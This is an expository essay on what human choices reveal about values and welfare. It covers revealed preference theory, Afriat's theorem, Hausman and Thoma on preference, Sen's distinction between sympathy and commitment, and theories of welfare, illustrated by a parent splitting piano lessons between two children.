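# Inferring values from human choices when people hold non-welfare commitments

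## Choices, preferences and welfare

A parent can afford ten piano lessons for two children, Ann and Ben, and Ann would gain far more from each lesson than Ben would. The parent buys five lessons for each child.

Someone who sees only this purchase cannot tell which values led the parent to make it. The parent may think an equal split is best for the children, because Ben would resent anything else. Or the parent may think it wrong to favour one child, and accept a worse result to avoid doing so.

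Economists and philosophers have argued about what choices show since at least the 1930s, when some economists tried to base consumer theory on purchases alone. Cost-benefit analysts judge policies partly by what people would choose, and AI developers train systems on human choices. Both can go wrong if they treat every choice as a sign of welfare, meaning how well a person's life goes for that person. People also act on what the economist Amartya Sen called commitments, motives that can lead them to choose something they expect to be worse for themselves. Some commitments, such as keeping a promise or treating one's children equally, do not aim at anyone's welfare, and these non-welfare commitments are especially hard to account for when drawing inferences from choices.

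### Revealed preference

In his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics*, Samuelson (1970) recalled that when he started out, economists held that people act to maximise their utility. When asked what utility was, some replied that people would not have acted as they did unless it maximised their satisfaction. Samuelson said this boils down to "people do what they do". He wanted to know which facts about prices and purchases could disprove the hypothesis.

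His proposal, which he published in 1938, starts from a simple thought. If a person buys one bundle of goods when another was affordable, the person reveals a preference for the first. Write xₜ for the bundle that the person buys on occasion t, pₜ for the prices on that occasion, and pₜ·x for the cost of any bundle x at those prices. The person directly reveals a preference for xₜ over x whenever

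pₜ·xₜ ≥ pₜ·x.

The weak axiom of revealed preference is a consistency condition on such choices. In words, a person who reveals a preference for one bundle over a different one never reveals the opposite preference on another occasion. In symbols, for two different bundles xₜ and xₛ,

if pₜ·xₜ ≥ pₜ·xₛ, then pₛ·xₛ < pₛ·xₜ.

So if the person later buys xₛ, it must be because xₜ has become too expensive.

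Suppose that Ann and Ben have different teachers, whose fees change from one year to the next, and that the parent buys as follows.

| | Price of Ann's lesson | Price of Ben's lesson | Lessons bought (Ann, Ben) | Total cost | Cost of the other year's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10 | 20 | 1, 4 | 90 | 60 |
| Year 2 | 20 | 10 | 4, 1 | 90 | 60 |

In each year the parent could have bought the other year's bundle and had 30 left for more lessons. If more lessons are better than fewer, the first purchase implies that the parent ranks (1, 4) above (4, 1), and the second implies the reverse. These purchases violate the weak axiom, and no utility function that rises with the number of lessons can explain them.

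The weak axiom compares purchases only two at a time. Peters and Wakker (1996) point out that this is enough to rule out circular preferences when there are only two goods. With three or more, a person can satisfy the axiom and still reveal a preference for x over y, for y over z and for z over x. Samuelson had guessed that ruling out these longer cycles would capture everything that utility maximisation implies about demand, but he could not prove it and left the idea out of his published paper. The economist Hendrik Houthakker proved it in 1950 with his strong axiom, which rules out cycles of any length.

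Both men assumed, as Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, explain, that an economist could observe a person's whole demand function, that is, what the person would buy at every combination of prices and income. Nobody has data like that. In 1967 Sydney Afriat started instead from a finite list of purchases, and the condition he used now goes by the name of the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. Say that xₜ R xₛ if a chain of directly revealed preferences leads from xₜ to xₛ, through any number of other purchases. GARP then requires that

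if xₜ R xₛ, then pₛ·xₛ ≤ pₛ·xₜ.

The condition requires that if a chain of choices ranks xₜ at least as high as xₛ, the person never buys xₛ when xₜ is strictly cheaper. It is slightly looser than Houthakker's condition because it allows ties, so a person who is indifferent between two bundles of equal cost may buy one this week and the other next week.

Afriat's theorem states that a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function rationalises it. A function rationalises the list if it gives the bundle bought on each occasion at least as much utility as every other bundle the person could then afford. If the function did not have to be increasing, any list could be rationalised, because a constant function, which gives every bundle the same utility, rationalises any purchases, as Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) note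 in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*. Requiring the function to be concave adds nothing testable with ordinary budgets, since if an increasing function rationalises a list, an increasing, concave function does too.

### What the utility function measures

The parent who always splits equally passes Afriat's test. Suppose prices are as in the table, but the parent spends 90 in the first year on three lessons for each child and 120 in the second year on four each. In the second year, the parent could have bought three each but chose four. In the first year, four each would have cost 120, which was more than the budget of 90. The two purchases do not conflict, so the theorem guarantees that a utility function fits them.

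The proof also shows how to build one. It assigns to each purchase a number uₜ, which serves as its utility, and a positive number λₜ, which serves as the value of an extra unit of money on that occasion. For every pair of purchases these numbers must satisfy

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ).

For the parent, u₁ = 3, u₂ = 4 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1/30 will do. The utility of any bundle x is then the smallest value that uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ) takes across the recorded purchases. With a lessons for Ann and b lessons for Ben, this works out as

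U(a, b) = the smaller of (a + 2b)/3 and (2a + b)/3.

At both years' prices, the equal split gives the highest value of U that the parent can afford.

Other functions fit the parent's purchases just as well. One is V(a, b) = the smaller of a and b, which counts only the lessons of the child who has fewer. U and V differ in how they rank some bundles the parent never had the chance to buy. For example, U ranks eight lessons for Ann and three for Ben above four each (4⅔ to 4), while V ranks them below (3 to 4). The parent could not have bought the unequal bundle in either year, so the purchases do not show which ranking is correct.

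More purchases, at other prices and incomes, would help distinguish U from V but would not show what either function measures. V fits a parent who thinks that favouring a child is wrong, one who expects jealousy to spoil the lessons for both children, one who mainly wants to avoid quarrels at home, and even one who has not noticed that Ann learns faster. "Utility" in Afriat's theorem is a number that is higher for options ranked higher, and any other numbers in the same order would serve equally well. Nothing in the mathematics connects it to happiness, the good of the children or fairness.

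Statistical models of choice often allow for mistakes. Under the Boltzmann choice rule, for instance, people choose better options more often but not always. But allowing for mistakes doesn't settle what makes an option "better".

Beck (2024) observes in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that the theory ended up far from its original aim. Samuelson hoped to rid economics of utility, which was widely thought at the time to be unmeasurable. His successors turned the theory into tools for deriving utility functions from choices, which makes it easy to forget how little the word "utility" has come to mean.

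### Three senses of "preference"

The word "preference" causes the same trouble, because people use it for at least three different things.

In one sense, a preference is only a record of choices. "The parent prefers five lessons each to an eight-two split" then means only that the parent picks the former when both are available. Some economists accept this definition, known as revealed preference, outright. Hausman (2011), in *Revealed-Preference Theory*, a chapter of his book *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare*, quotes Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who say that "utility maximization" and "choice" are synonyms in the standard approach.

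"Preference" can also mean a ranking by one's own welfare. In this sense, the parent prefers whichever split they expect to be better for themselves. Sen found both uses in economists' writings.

Hausman rejects both and argues that economists in practice treat a preference as a total evaluation. In *Taking Preferences Seriously*, a review of the book, Decancq takes this to mean a ranking that reflects every consideration the person judges relevant, including moral and aesthetic considerations, passions and whims. This usage departs from everyday speech, in which someone who says "I'd have preferred to stay at home, but I had promised to go" leaves the promise out of the preference. In a total evaluation, the promise is one of the things the person weighs, so someone who goes because of it prefers to go.

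The parent's choices, preferences and welfare can differ. The parent's recorded choice is five lessons for each child. The equal split also ranks highest in the parent's total evaluation, which takes into account Ann's progress, Ben's feelings and the wrongness of favouritism. Yet the parent might have had a happier year if Ann had received eight lessons, because few things would please the parent more than hearing her play well. The children's welfare gives another ranking, which need not match any of these.

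Decancq reports that Hausman separates total evaluation from self-interest because very few people confuse the question "What do I prefer?" with the question "What is best for me?". This seems right, but evidence for it is easy to misread. Decancq supports the point with a 2012 survey study by Daniel Benjamin and colleagues, who found that "the happiness of your family" is a major component of individual welfare. But if a family's happiness is part of a person's own welfare, a choice made for the family does not necessarily go against that person's self-interest. It could reflect what Sen called sympathy, a concern for others that affects one's own welfare. Showing that preference and self-interest differ requires cases in which people knowingly choose what is worse for them.

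### Hausman and Thoma on revealed preference

Hausman argues that an observer cannot infer people's preferences from their behaviour without knowing something about their minds, because preferences determine choices only together with beliefs. Decancq quotes his best-known example, from *Romeo and Juliet*. Romeo finds Juliet in the tomb, believes that she is dead and takes poison. In fact she is alive, so his options are to die or to elope with her. If choice defined preference, Romeo would prefer death to a life with Juliet, which is absurd.

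The same goes for less dramatic choices. A parent who does not know that Ann learns faster may split the lessons equally to get the most progress for the money. A parent who knows this and splits them equally on principle makes the same purchase, so only information about their beliefs can distinguish the two. Decancq doubts that this matters much to other economists' daily work, since most of their applications involve fixed beliefs. That may be true for groceries, but in the parent's case the belief about who gains is in question.

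Beck describes another argument that philosophers commonly make against equating preference with choice. Economists use preferences to explain why people choose as they do. But if preferring the vegetarian dish is the same as choosing it, then "I chose it because I preferred it" means only "I chose it because I chose it".

Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) accepts part of the argument from belief. Thoma concedes that revealed preference theorists must consult the mind, but only to describe the options. According to Beck, she proposes two conditions for these descriptions. They should agree with what the person believes about the options, as long as those beliefs are consistent with each other, and they should include any feature that the person perceives and that affects the choice. On this approach, Romeo chose between dying and living on without Juliet. His choice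 then matches his preference, and a preference is still only a pattern of choice.

Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends the behavioural definition of preference on the grounds that it lets economists leave the causes of choice unspecified. People choose from habit, from impulse, from a sense of obligation and after long deliberation, and researchers have applied the same formal theory to rats and pigeons. A theory of consistent choice covers all these cases, whatever process produces the choice.

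Thoma also gives an example about coffee and tea. One morning she drinks coffee because she likes the taste, and the next she drinks tea because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. A single preference between "coffee" and "tea" cannot fit both days, so an economist's model has to rank much more detailed options, such as "coffee on a day without a meeting, when the flat is not running low on coffee". Thoma doubts that people have such detailed rankings in their heads. They have broader likes and worries, which lead to a choice. She concludes that the model's detailed ranking is better read as a summary of choices than as a state of mind. This also counts against total evaluation, if that means a judgement people have formed about every option.

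The first of Beck's two replies concerns the black box. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend mentalism, the view that preferences are as real as electrons and the other unobservable entities of science. A mentalist can define a preference by its causal role, as whatever inside a person responds to beliefs and produces choices, and can leave the inner workings as open as Thoma does. This definition also has more content than a summary of choices. Suppose a person chooses coffee over tea but would switch before a meeting, and we observe her only on days without meetings. "Coffee over tea" correctly summarises the choices we observe, but it is a false account of what produces them.

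Beck also replies that the second of Thoma's two conditions brings motives back into the theory. A feature makes a difference to a person's choice because the person cares about it. To decide which features belong in the description, the observer therefore needs to know what the person cares about, which the theory was supposed to make unnecessary. Thoma could answer that the test is still behavioural, because the observer changes what the person believes about the option and sees whether the choice changes. But an observer who runs this test still learns something about the person's motives, whatever the theory calls it.

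Beck's argument seems stronger, but the dispute matters less for the parent's case than one might expect. If Thoma is right, a sense of obligation belongs in the black box, and the parent's "preference" for an equal split carries no information about it. If Hausman is right, the obligation enters the preference but is mixed with every other consideration, so someone who knows the parent's full ranking still does not know how much of it reflects anyone's good. Thoma and Hausman also both have to decide how to describe the options. An observer can list "treats the children equally" as a feature of the five-five split, and the parent's choices will then look consistent. But an observer who is free to add any feature can make every record of choices consistent, because no two choices will ever concern the same options, and GARP then rules nothing out.

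### Theories of welfare

Whether the equal split reduces the parent's welfare depends on what welfare is, and Decancq distinguishes three main views. Hedonists hold that only mental states are good in themselves, so welfare consists of pleasure or happiness. Objective list theorists hold that certain things make a life go better whatever the person wants; the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, for example, has proposed a list of ten aspects of human flourishing. Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. Many count only the desires a person would have after reflecting carefully on the facts, and Decancq names John Rawls as a leading proponent of this version.

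Hedonists and objective list theorists can easily say that the parent gave something up. Ann plays less well than she might have, the parent misses the pleasure of hearing her, and other goods on the list need not make up for it. Desire theorists have more difficulty saying this. If every satisfied preference adds to welfare, and preferences are total evaluations, then a well-informed parent who splits the lessons equally gets what they most want and cannot have chosen the option that is worse for them. Hausman objects, in Decancq's summary, that people want many things that have no bearing on their own lives. Hausman borrows Derek Parfit's case of someone who wants a sick stranger to recover. If the stranger recovers, the wish comes true, but it is hard to believe that the wisher's life has gone any better. Decancq found this objection hard to assess because Hausman never defines precisely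 what it means for something to be good for a person.

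## Sympathy and commitment in Amartya Sen's account

Much of the modern argument about preference and welfare goes back to Sen's *Rational Fools* (1977). Sen starts with the economist Francis Edgeworth, who wrote in 1881 that the first principle of economics is that "every agent is actuated only by ...". Edgeworth himself thought the typical man of his century was "an impure egoist, a mixed utilitarian", but he relied on the principle because he was studying war and trade, where he expected selfishness to prevail. Sen asked why later economists had kept the principle.

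Sen thinks economists assume self-interest partly because of a question they inherited. Since Adam Smith, they have asked whether people who pursue only their own interests, guided by prices, could produce an orderly economy. Anyone who takes up that question has to assume people are selfish, whether or not they really are.

Sen also argues that egoism can be built into the definition of utility. If economists infer your preferences from your choices and call the result your utility, then you maximise your own utility as long as your choices are consistent, whether you are an egoist or a "raving altruist". No consistent set of choices could therefore count against egoism in this sense.

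Sen's main complaint is that economists give each person one ranking of options and use it to represent the person's interests, their welfare, their view of what is right, and what they actually choose. Yet the parent with up to ten piano lessons to buy could have a different answer for each. Buying none would save the most money. Giving Ann eight would make the parent happiest. The parent thinks five each would be right. And on the day, with Ann pleading, the parent might buy six for her and four for Ben. No single ranking can put all of these first. Sen uses the term "rational fool" for someone who really had one ranking for every purpose and so would see no difference between interests, welfare, what is right, and choice.

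### The two boys and the apples

Sen separates choice from welfare by distinguishing two ways of caring about other people. Sympathy is concern for others that directly affects one's own welfare. On his first definition, a person acts from commitment when they choose something they believe will leave them worse off than another available option. In his example, a person who learns that someone is torturing others shows sympathy if the news makes them sick, and commitment if they feel no worse off but think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it.

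Sympathy fits into standard economics without much trouble. The economist Gary Becker made concern for others part of a person's utility, as Osmani, in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, explains. In a simple version, a person's welfare is

W = c + sV,

where c is what the person gets from their own consumption, V is someone else's welfare and s is the strength of the sympathy. The person can go on maximising W, and will help the other whenever the gain in sV is larger than the loss in c. Sen therefore calls action from sympathy egoistic in an important sense. Commitment has no such route through W.

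The same act can come from sympathy or commitment, as Sen shows with a story about two boys, A and B, who find a large apple and a small one. A tells B to choose, and B takes the large apple. A complains that this was unfair. B asks which one A would have taken, and A says the small one, of course. B replies that A has nothing to complain about, because he got the apple he would have chosen.

B's reply would be a good one if A would have chosen the small apple out of sympathy. Suppose each boy would get 10 units of pleasure from the large apple and 6 from the small, and A gains s units of welfare from each unit of B's pleasure. A's welfare is then 6 + 10s with the small apple and 10 + 6s with the large one. He does better with the small apple only if s is greater than 1, which means he gains more from B's pleasure than from an equal pleasure of his own. A boy like that should be delighted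 to see B take the large apple. Sen infers from A's anger that he would probably have chosen the small one out of commitment.

Peacock (2011), in *Sen's Apples*, uses the story to explain a kind of commitment that consists in following social norms. A may follow a rule of manners that whoever chooses should leave the larger apple, and he may resent B for ignoring it. His anger does not prove this. He may have wanted credit for his generosity, which B's choice denied him, or he may have been lying about which apple he would have taken. But what A said, and how he reacted when B's choice left him the small apple, are better evidence of his motive than watching him pick that apple himself would have been.

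### Goals changed and goals set aside

In his later work, Sen divided the economists' picture of self-interest into three assumptions: a person's welfare depends only on their own consumption, their only goal is to maximise their own welfare, and they choose only in pursuit of their own goals. Sympathy contradicts the first but is compatible with the other two. A parent who wants their child to flourish for the child's own sake, even if the parent ends up worse off, also contradicts the second. Sen's most disputed claim is that commitment can contradict the third as well.

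Cudd reports in *Commitment as Motivation* that the philosopher Philip Pettit named the two kinds of commitment that Sen's account implies. A goal-modifying commitment changes what a person is trying to achieve. A goal-displacing commitment leads the person to act on the goals of someone else, a group or a moral norm instead of their own.

Sen's main example of the second kind is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two neighbours must each decide, without knowing what the other will do, whether to help clear a shared path. The table gives one neighbour's actual ranking of the outcomes and two other rankings the neighbour might act on instead.

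| Who clears the path | Actual ranking | "Assurance" ranking | "Other-regarding" ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the other neighbour | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Both | 2nd | 1st | 1st |
| Neither | 3rd | 3rd | 4th |
| Only this neighbour | 4th | 4th | 2nd |

On their actual ranking, each neighbour does better to stay at home whatever the other does. If both reason this way, nobody clears the path, and both get their third choice when they could have had their second. If both act as if they had the other-regarding ranking, they clear it together. They also clear it if both act on the assurance ranking and each expects the other to turn up. Sen argues that people can act on one of these other rankings while still having their actual one.

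Sen also suggested that people rank different rankings of results. For example, someone may wish that they cared more about the path and less about their free afternoon. This kind of "meta-ranking" makes room for moral judgement, which a single ranking of results does not.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson objected that Sen had not explained why it is rational to act as if one had goals one does not have. Cudd answers that the neighbours do better this way, even by their actual rankings. That is true of the two together, but each would do better still by staying at home while the other worked. Cudd's answer therefore works only for someone who already asks what "we" should do.

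Pettit makes a more fundamental objection, that Sen's second kind of commitment cannot explain any intentional act. On the usual philosophical view, an agent acts to achieve its goals. If a commitment moves me without becoming my goal, something outside me is producing my behaviour and I am hardly acting at all. If I do adopt the commitment as a reason for what I do, it has become one of my goals, and so has modified my goals without displacing them.

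Cudd replies by widening agency to cover any behaviour that responds to norms, including norms that people have absorbed and no longer think about. In one of her examples, a student called Anil picks a mango because he habitually cooks the food of his homeland. He responds to a norm of his community without aiming at anything on its behalf. This gives Sen some cases of displaced goals, but they are the least deliberate ones, since people who keep a promise that leaves them worse off usually know what they are doing.

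A better reply distinguishes having a goal from following a rule. Sen (2005), in *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?*, argues that people can follow rules that go beyond the pursuit of their own goals, even when those goals include concern for others. He later gave the example of an airline passenger enjoying the sun in a window seat. A neighbour asks the passenger to lower the shade so that he can see his screen and play a computer game. The passenger thinks the game is a waste of time, but lowers the shade anyway. It would be odd to say that the passenger has acquired the goal of helping the neighbour play. Someone with that goal would look for other ways to help, perhaps by offering a charger when the battery ran low, whereas the passenger does only what the neighbour asked.

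Pettit could answer that the passenger's goal was to be considerate. Peter and Schmid (2005) report in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* that he separates "phenomenal" from "non-phenomenal" desires. Roughly, the passenger may feel no wish to lower the shade but still want to do so, in the thin sense that anyone who acts on purpose wants to do what they are doing. In this sense Pettit is right that every intentional act serves a goal. But the claim then resembles the definition of utility that Sen attacked in 1977, because no act could count against it. It also hides a difference in behaviour. Someone whose goal is that people keep their promises would break one promise to stop two strangers from breaking theirs, while someone who simply follows the rule would keep the promise.

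Hans Bernhard Schmid defends Sen in another way. He thinks it makes sense to speak of acting on goals other than one's own when the goals are collective. A choir member may sing quietly because the choir needs it, even though this serves no private goal of hers. Pettit can call the choir's goal hers too, since she is a member, but she holds it only as part of the group.

### What commitment opposes

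Sen calls choices from commitment "counter-preferential", but Hausman thinks this is the wrong description. As Peter and Schmid explain, Hausman and Pettit agree with Sen that commitments matter and that economists have neglected them, but they think rational choice theory has room for them. In Hausman's view, a preference is a total evaluation, so a person's commitments have already helped to shape it. The parent who splits the lessons equally out of fairness prefers the equal split, even though it goes against their own expected welfare.

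Much of this disagreement is about the word "preference". When Sen says that commitment breaks the link between choice and preference, he is rejecting the assumption that whatever a person chooses must be at least as good *for that person* as the alternatives. Hausman rejects it too, but he uses "preference" to mean the ranking that, together with beliefs, explains what people do, whether or not that ranking reflects their welfare. This usage seems clearer, though anyone who wants to measure welfare still faces the same difficulty.

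Hausman's description also suggests that one could recognise a commitment by comparing what a person chose with what they expected to be best for themselves. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, argues that this is not enough, pointing to a second, broader definition in "Rational Fools". Under this definition, a committed choice may also be the best one for the chooser's welfare, as long as that is not why they made it. A person acted from commitment if they would have chosen the same option even if they had expected another to be better for them.

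On this reading, a committed person may expect their choice to maximize their welfare, raise it somewhat, leave it unchanged or lower it. An action is based on sympathy only if it makes both the person acting and someone else better off, and the person acts because of their own benefit and would not act without it.

Peacock needs the chooser's reason to classify a case that would otherwise count as both sympathy and commitment. Suppose a man expects 10 units of welfare from going on holiday, 7 from staying to nurse a sick friend, and 4 from staying at home alone. He nurses the friend because he wants the relief of seeing him recover. His motive is sympathy, but by Sen's first definition he has also acted from commitment, because he expected more welfare from the holiday. Peacock counts this as sympathy alone, since the man acted for his own relief. The case is a little strange, because someone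 who wanted only to feel better would presumably have gone on holiday. Peacock replies that Sen describes sympathetic people as pursuing their own welfare but never says they must maximise it.

Peacock's reading seems closest to what Sen wrote, and it fits the parent's case well. A parent who splits the lessons out of fairness is still acting out of fairness if the split also makes for a happy home. But the test doesn't clearly classify choices made from two motives, each strong enough by itself. A parent who would have split the lessons for peace alone or for fairness alone passes the test for commitment, even though sympathy was also a motive.

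The reading also makes commitment very broad, because Peacock includes in it any concern for another person's welfare that does not depend on one's own. A parent who gives Ann eight lessons purely for her sake, and expects to be worse off for it, acts from commitment, and so does a parent who insists on five each. Sen's division between sympathy and commitment does not separate these two parents, even though the first parent's choice is evidence about what is good for Ann and the second's may not be evidence about anyone's welfare.

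### The last apple

Commitments can also lead people to violate the consistency conditions on which revealed preference theory depends. Sen's best-known example is a guest who would like an apple but does not want to seem greedy. She takes nothing when only one apple is left on the table, but takes an apple when there are two.

Write x for taking a particular apple, z for taking the other one and y for taking nothing. The guest's choices are then

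from {x, y}, she chooses y;

from {x, y, z}, she chooses x.

These choices violate the weak axiom, applied to menus instead of budgets, because the guest picks y over x from one menu and x over y from the other. She also violates contraction consistency, which requires that an option chosen from a menu still be chosen when other options are removed. Unless she is indifferent between x and y, no utility function over x, y and z can fit her choices, because y would have to have more utility than x to explain the first choice and less to explain the second.

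She is not confused, though. Osmani quotes Sen's remark that "for each menu there is a clear and cogent ordering". Her ranking of x and y changes with the other options available, which Sen calls menu dependence. He concludes that nobody can judge whether choices are consistent without also knowing what the person is trying to do.

The usual repair is to describe the options more fully. Sen distinguishes a culmination outcome, such as having an apple, from a comprehensive outcome, which includes how it came about. (The two boys' quarrel turns on this difference, since A has the small apple whoever chooses.) If "taking the last apple" and "taking an apple and leaving one" are different options, the guest can rank them like this:

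take an apple and leave one > take nothing > take the last apple.

Both of her choices now fit one ranking, and the violation disappears.

An observer who may add any feature can make any choices look consistent, so the repair can be tested only if the observer uses a few features that the person might plausibly care about, such as "leaves one for somebody else". If that feature explains the guest's behaviour, she should also take an apple from a bowl of four, refuse the last pear, and perhaps take the last apple once everyone else has eaten. The observer gets these predictions from a guess about her motives, so the repair supports Sen's conclusion as much as it saves the axioms.

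Menu dependence is not always a sign of commitment either. In Cudd's version of the example, a person leaves the last mango either to avoid looking selfish or to avoid depriving someone else. The first motive could be concern for reputation, and so self-interested. Another of Sen's examples involves no norm. Someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would have gone home if the acquaintance had offered a choice of tea or cocaine, because the extra option changes what the guest believes about the host.

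### What an observer can infer

Suppose an observer sees the parent buy five lessons for each child. For Sen, the purchase may be a compromise among several considerations, only one of which is the parent's own welfare, so the observer has to look at evidence other than choices, such as what the parent says. If commitments can also lead the parent to set goals aside, even a complete list of the parent's goals might not predict the purchase. On Pettit's view, the observer can infer that the equal split serves one of the parent's goals, which could be that both children do well or that the parent treats them alike. Those two goals would lead to different choices if Ben lost interest in the piano.

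On Hausman's account, an observer who knows what the parent believed can treat the purchase as evidence of the parent's total evaluation. To learn whether the parent gave anything up, the observer also needs to know how well off the parent expected to be under each split. On Peacock's reading, even if the parent expected the equal split to bring the happiest year, the observer must also find out whether the parent would have made the same purchase expecting a worse one.

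## When a choice is evidence of what is good for the chooser

Analysts who use choices to measure welfare seldom know how well off people expected to be under each option. When a government considers cleaning up a lake, for example, its economists may estimate what residents would pay for cleaner water and count the sum as a gain in their welfare. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) give a five-step argument about what could justify this.

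1. People sometimes prefer an option for reasons other than their own good.
2. Even people who care only about their own good sometimes prefer what is worse for them, because they believe something false.
3. So getting what one prefers is not the same thing as being well off.
4. But people who are concerned with their own interests, and who judge those interests reasonably well, tend to prefer what is good for them.
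5. So in those circumstances, economists can treat preferences as evidence of welfare, whatever welfare turns out to be.

A doctor can likewise treat a fever as evidence of an infection without thinking that the infection consists in the fever.

In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, Hausman (2012) holds that preferring one thing to another never makes it better for the person, even if the preference is "informed, rational, and generally spruced up". Someone who accepts the first two steps could still say that welfare consists in satisfying preferences that rest on true beliefs, but Hausman rejects this too.

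### Self-interested, well informed and undistorted

Hausman later summed up the conditions by saying that preferences are good evidence of welfare when they are self-interested, well informed and undistorted. Each condition is harder to apply than it looks.

A woman turns down a job that pays 10,000 a year more because she would have to move away from her elderly father. She promised her mother that she would look after him, and she also likes the town. Her choice shows that these two motives together outweigh 10,000 a year, but not how much each contributes. If living in the town is worth 3,000 a year to her and the promise accounts for the rest, she has given up 7,000 a year in welfare by staying. An analyst who assumes the choice was self-interested will wrongly conclude that staying made her better off.

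Being well informed takes more than knowing the facts. Suppose a man takes a better job an hour's drive from home. He knows the salary, the hours and the distance, but he misjudges his own interests because he doesn't foresee how much he will come to hate the drive. People probably judge best when they have faced the same choice many times, so what someone buys for breakfast may be better evidence of their welfare than the career they choose.

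Distortion is the hardest of the three to recognise. A woman whose parents taught her to put her brothers first gives them most of an inheritance and sincerely says she wants it that way. She may have learned to want little because she never had much, which philosophers call adaptation. Or she may have thought it over and committed herself to her brothers. Either way, her choice is poor evidence of what is good for her, but only adaptation gives others a reason to think she needs help. To tell which, an observer needs some idea of what she would have wanted if she had been raised differently.

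The parent who splits the piano lessons out of fairness is not choosing out of self-interest, so the purchase is not good evidence of what is good for the parent. It could still be evidence of what is good for Ann and Ben if the parent was aiming at their good and judges it well. Hausman and McPherson discuss only what choices show about the chooser's own welfare, but the same reasoning seems to apply to people who choose for others.

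### Sarch's objection

In *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Sarch (2015) objects that more work is needed to show that self-interested preferences are reliable evidence of welfare, or even the best evidence available.

"Self-interested preference" could mean two things. It could mean a preference about one's own life, but that includes "I want to be someone who keeps promises," and acting on that preference can leave a person worse off. It could also mean the ranking a person reaches by asking only "What would be best for me?" That excludes commitments such as promises, but a self-interested preference is then the person's opinion about their own welfare, and whether it is good evidence depends entirely on how well they judge their welfare.

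Testing how well people judge their own welfare means comparing their preferences with a separate measure of their welfare. This seems to require the theory of welfare that Hausman and McPherson hoped to do without. Hausman answers that everyone knows health, happiness and enjoyment usually make a life go better, and that economists can rely on this knowledge without a definition. Similarly, people made useful thermometers before they had a good theory of heat, by checking them against things that were plainly hot or cold. This answer works for someone who chooses contaminated water by mistake, but it helps less with the parent, who gives up some pleasure and keeps a clear conscience, because theories of welfare differ on how much a clear conscience adds to welfare.

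### If satisfied preferences were welfare

These difficulties would matter less if welfare consisted in getting what one prefers. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, distinguishes three versions of this view. Actual-preference theorists count whatever people prefer. Ideal-preference theorists count what people would prefer if they had complete information and unlimited powers of reasoning. Fumagalli defends an intermediate version, which counts reasonably consistent preferences that people can form from accurate information and careful judgement.

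In the 1980s the philosopher Mark Overvold argued that theories of this kind make self-sacrifice impossible. Suppose a woman runs into a burning house to save a neighbour's child. She knows she will probably die but, all things considered, prefers to go in. Like the well-informed parent who splits the lessons equally, she gets what she most wants, so on these theories she has sacrificed nothing.

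A preference theorist could reply by counting all the preferences a person has over a lifetime. At the door of the house, she most wants to go in, but if she stayed outside she might live another forty years and satisfy thousands of other preferences. Counting those preferences makes self-sacrifice possible again. But her informed choice then no longer shows which option is better for her, so an observer is no better off than under Hausman's view.

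Another reply, proposed by Overvold, is to count only preferences for things that could not happen unless the person existed at the time. This excludes the wish in Parfit's case that a sick stranger recover, because the stranger could recover even after the person who wished for it had died.

Overvold's test excludes many wishes about other people, but it lets through commitments about one's own conduct, so it excludes too little for the present purpose. The parent's preference "that I treat my children equally" passes because the parent cannot treat them equally without existing. The preference "that I keep my promise" passes for the same reason.

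Richard Arneson's restriction is stricter. Voorhoeve explains in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* that Arneson counts only the preferences a person would have on their own behalf after ideal deliberation, with full information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. If the parent, thinking only of themselves, would rather hear Ann play well, the equal split is worse for the parent. This seems right, but no one can infer this preference from the purchase, because the parent was not choosing on their own behalf.

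Voorhoeve adds a difficulty that affects commitments in particular, which is that people care about which preferences they have. Someone committed to ending world poverty would regard ceasing to care about it as a loss. In Voorhoeve's example, Paul, a struggling artist, considers becoming a successful banker with a banker's values. On a scale from 0 (the worst life) to 1 (the best), he rates that life 0.3 by his present values but would rate it 1 after the change. If we judge the banker's life by his future values, we ignore his present interest in remaining an artist, but if we use his present values, we apply standards he would no longer hold. Voorhoeve takes this as a reason to measure welfare by a list of goods that people with different values can all recognise.

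Fumagalli replies to cases like Parfit's that every theory of welfare has disputed cases, that many other cases are not in dispute, and that informed-preference theorists can disagree with each other about cases involving strangers. He also objects that Hausman's view leaves it unclear what analysts should rely on when they cannot tell whether the conditions for good evidence hold, or know that they do not. Hausman concedes that these conditions often fail.

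This last point is a fair criticism of the evidential view as a practical method. But Fumagalli mentions preferences for self-sacrifice only in passing, though commitment matters most in those cases. A theory that leaves them open can be right about most purchases without resolving the parent's case.

### Defining welfare by choice

In *Beyond revealed preference*, Bernheim and Rangel define welfare directly in terms of choice, and so avoid the question of what makes a life go well. They wanted a method that would still work when people choose inconsistently, for instance because the order of the options affects them.

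Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, describes a choice situation as a pair (X, d). X is the set of available options, and d is an "ancillary condition", a feature of the setting that may affect the choice but that a planner does not count as relevant when judging the result. Examples are the time of the decision and which option is the default. Bernheim and Rangel then define a relation P\*:

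x P\* y if the person never chooses y in any situation where x is also available.

Suppose the parent chooses five lessons each over an eight-two split both on paper and on the website, in the morning and in the evening. Then five-five P\* eight-two, and Bernheim and Rangel count the equal split as better for the parent. But if the parent chooses eight-two whenever the website preselects it, P\* ranks neither split above the other, and Bernheim and Rangel don't conclude which is better for the parent. P\* has no cycles, so an analyst can always use it to look for options that no other option improves on.

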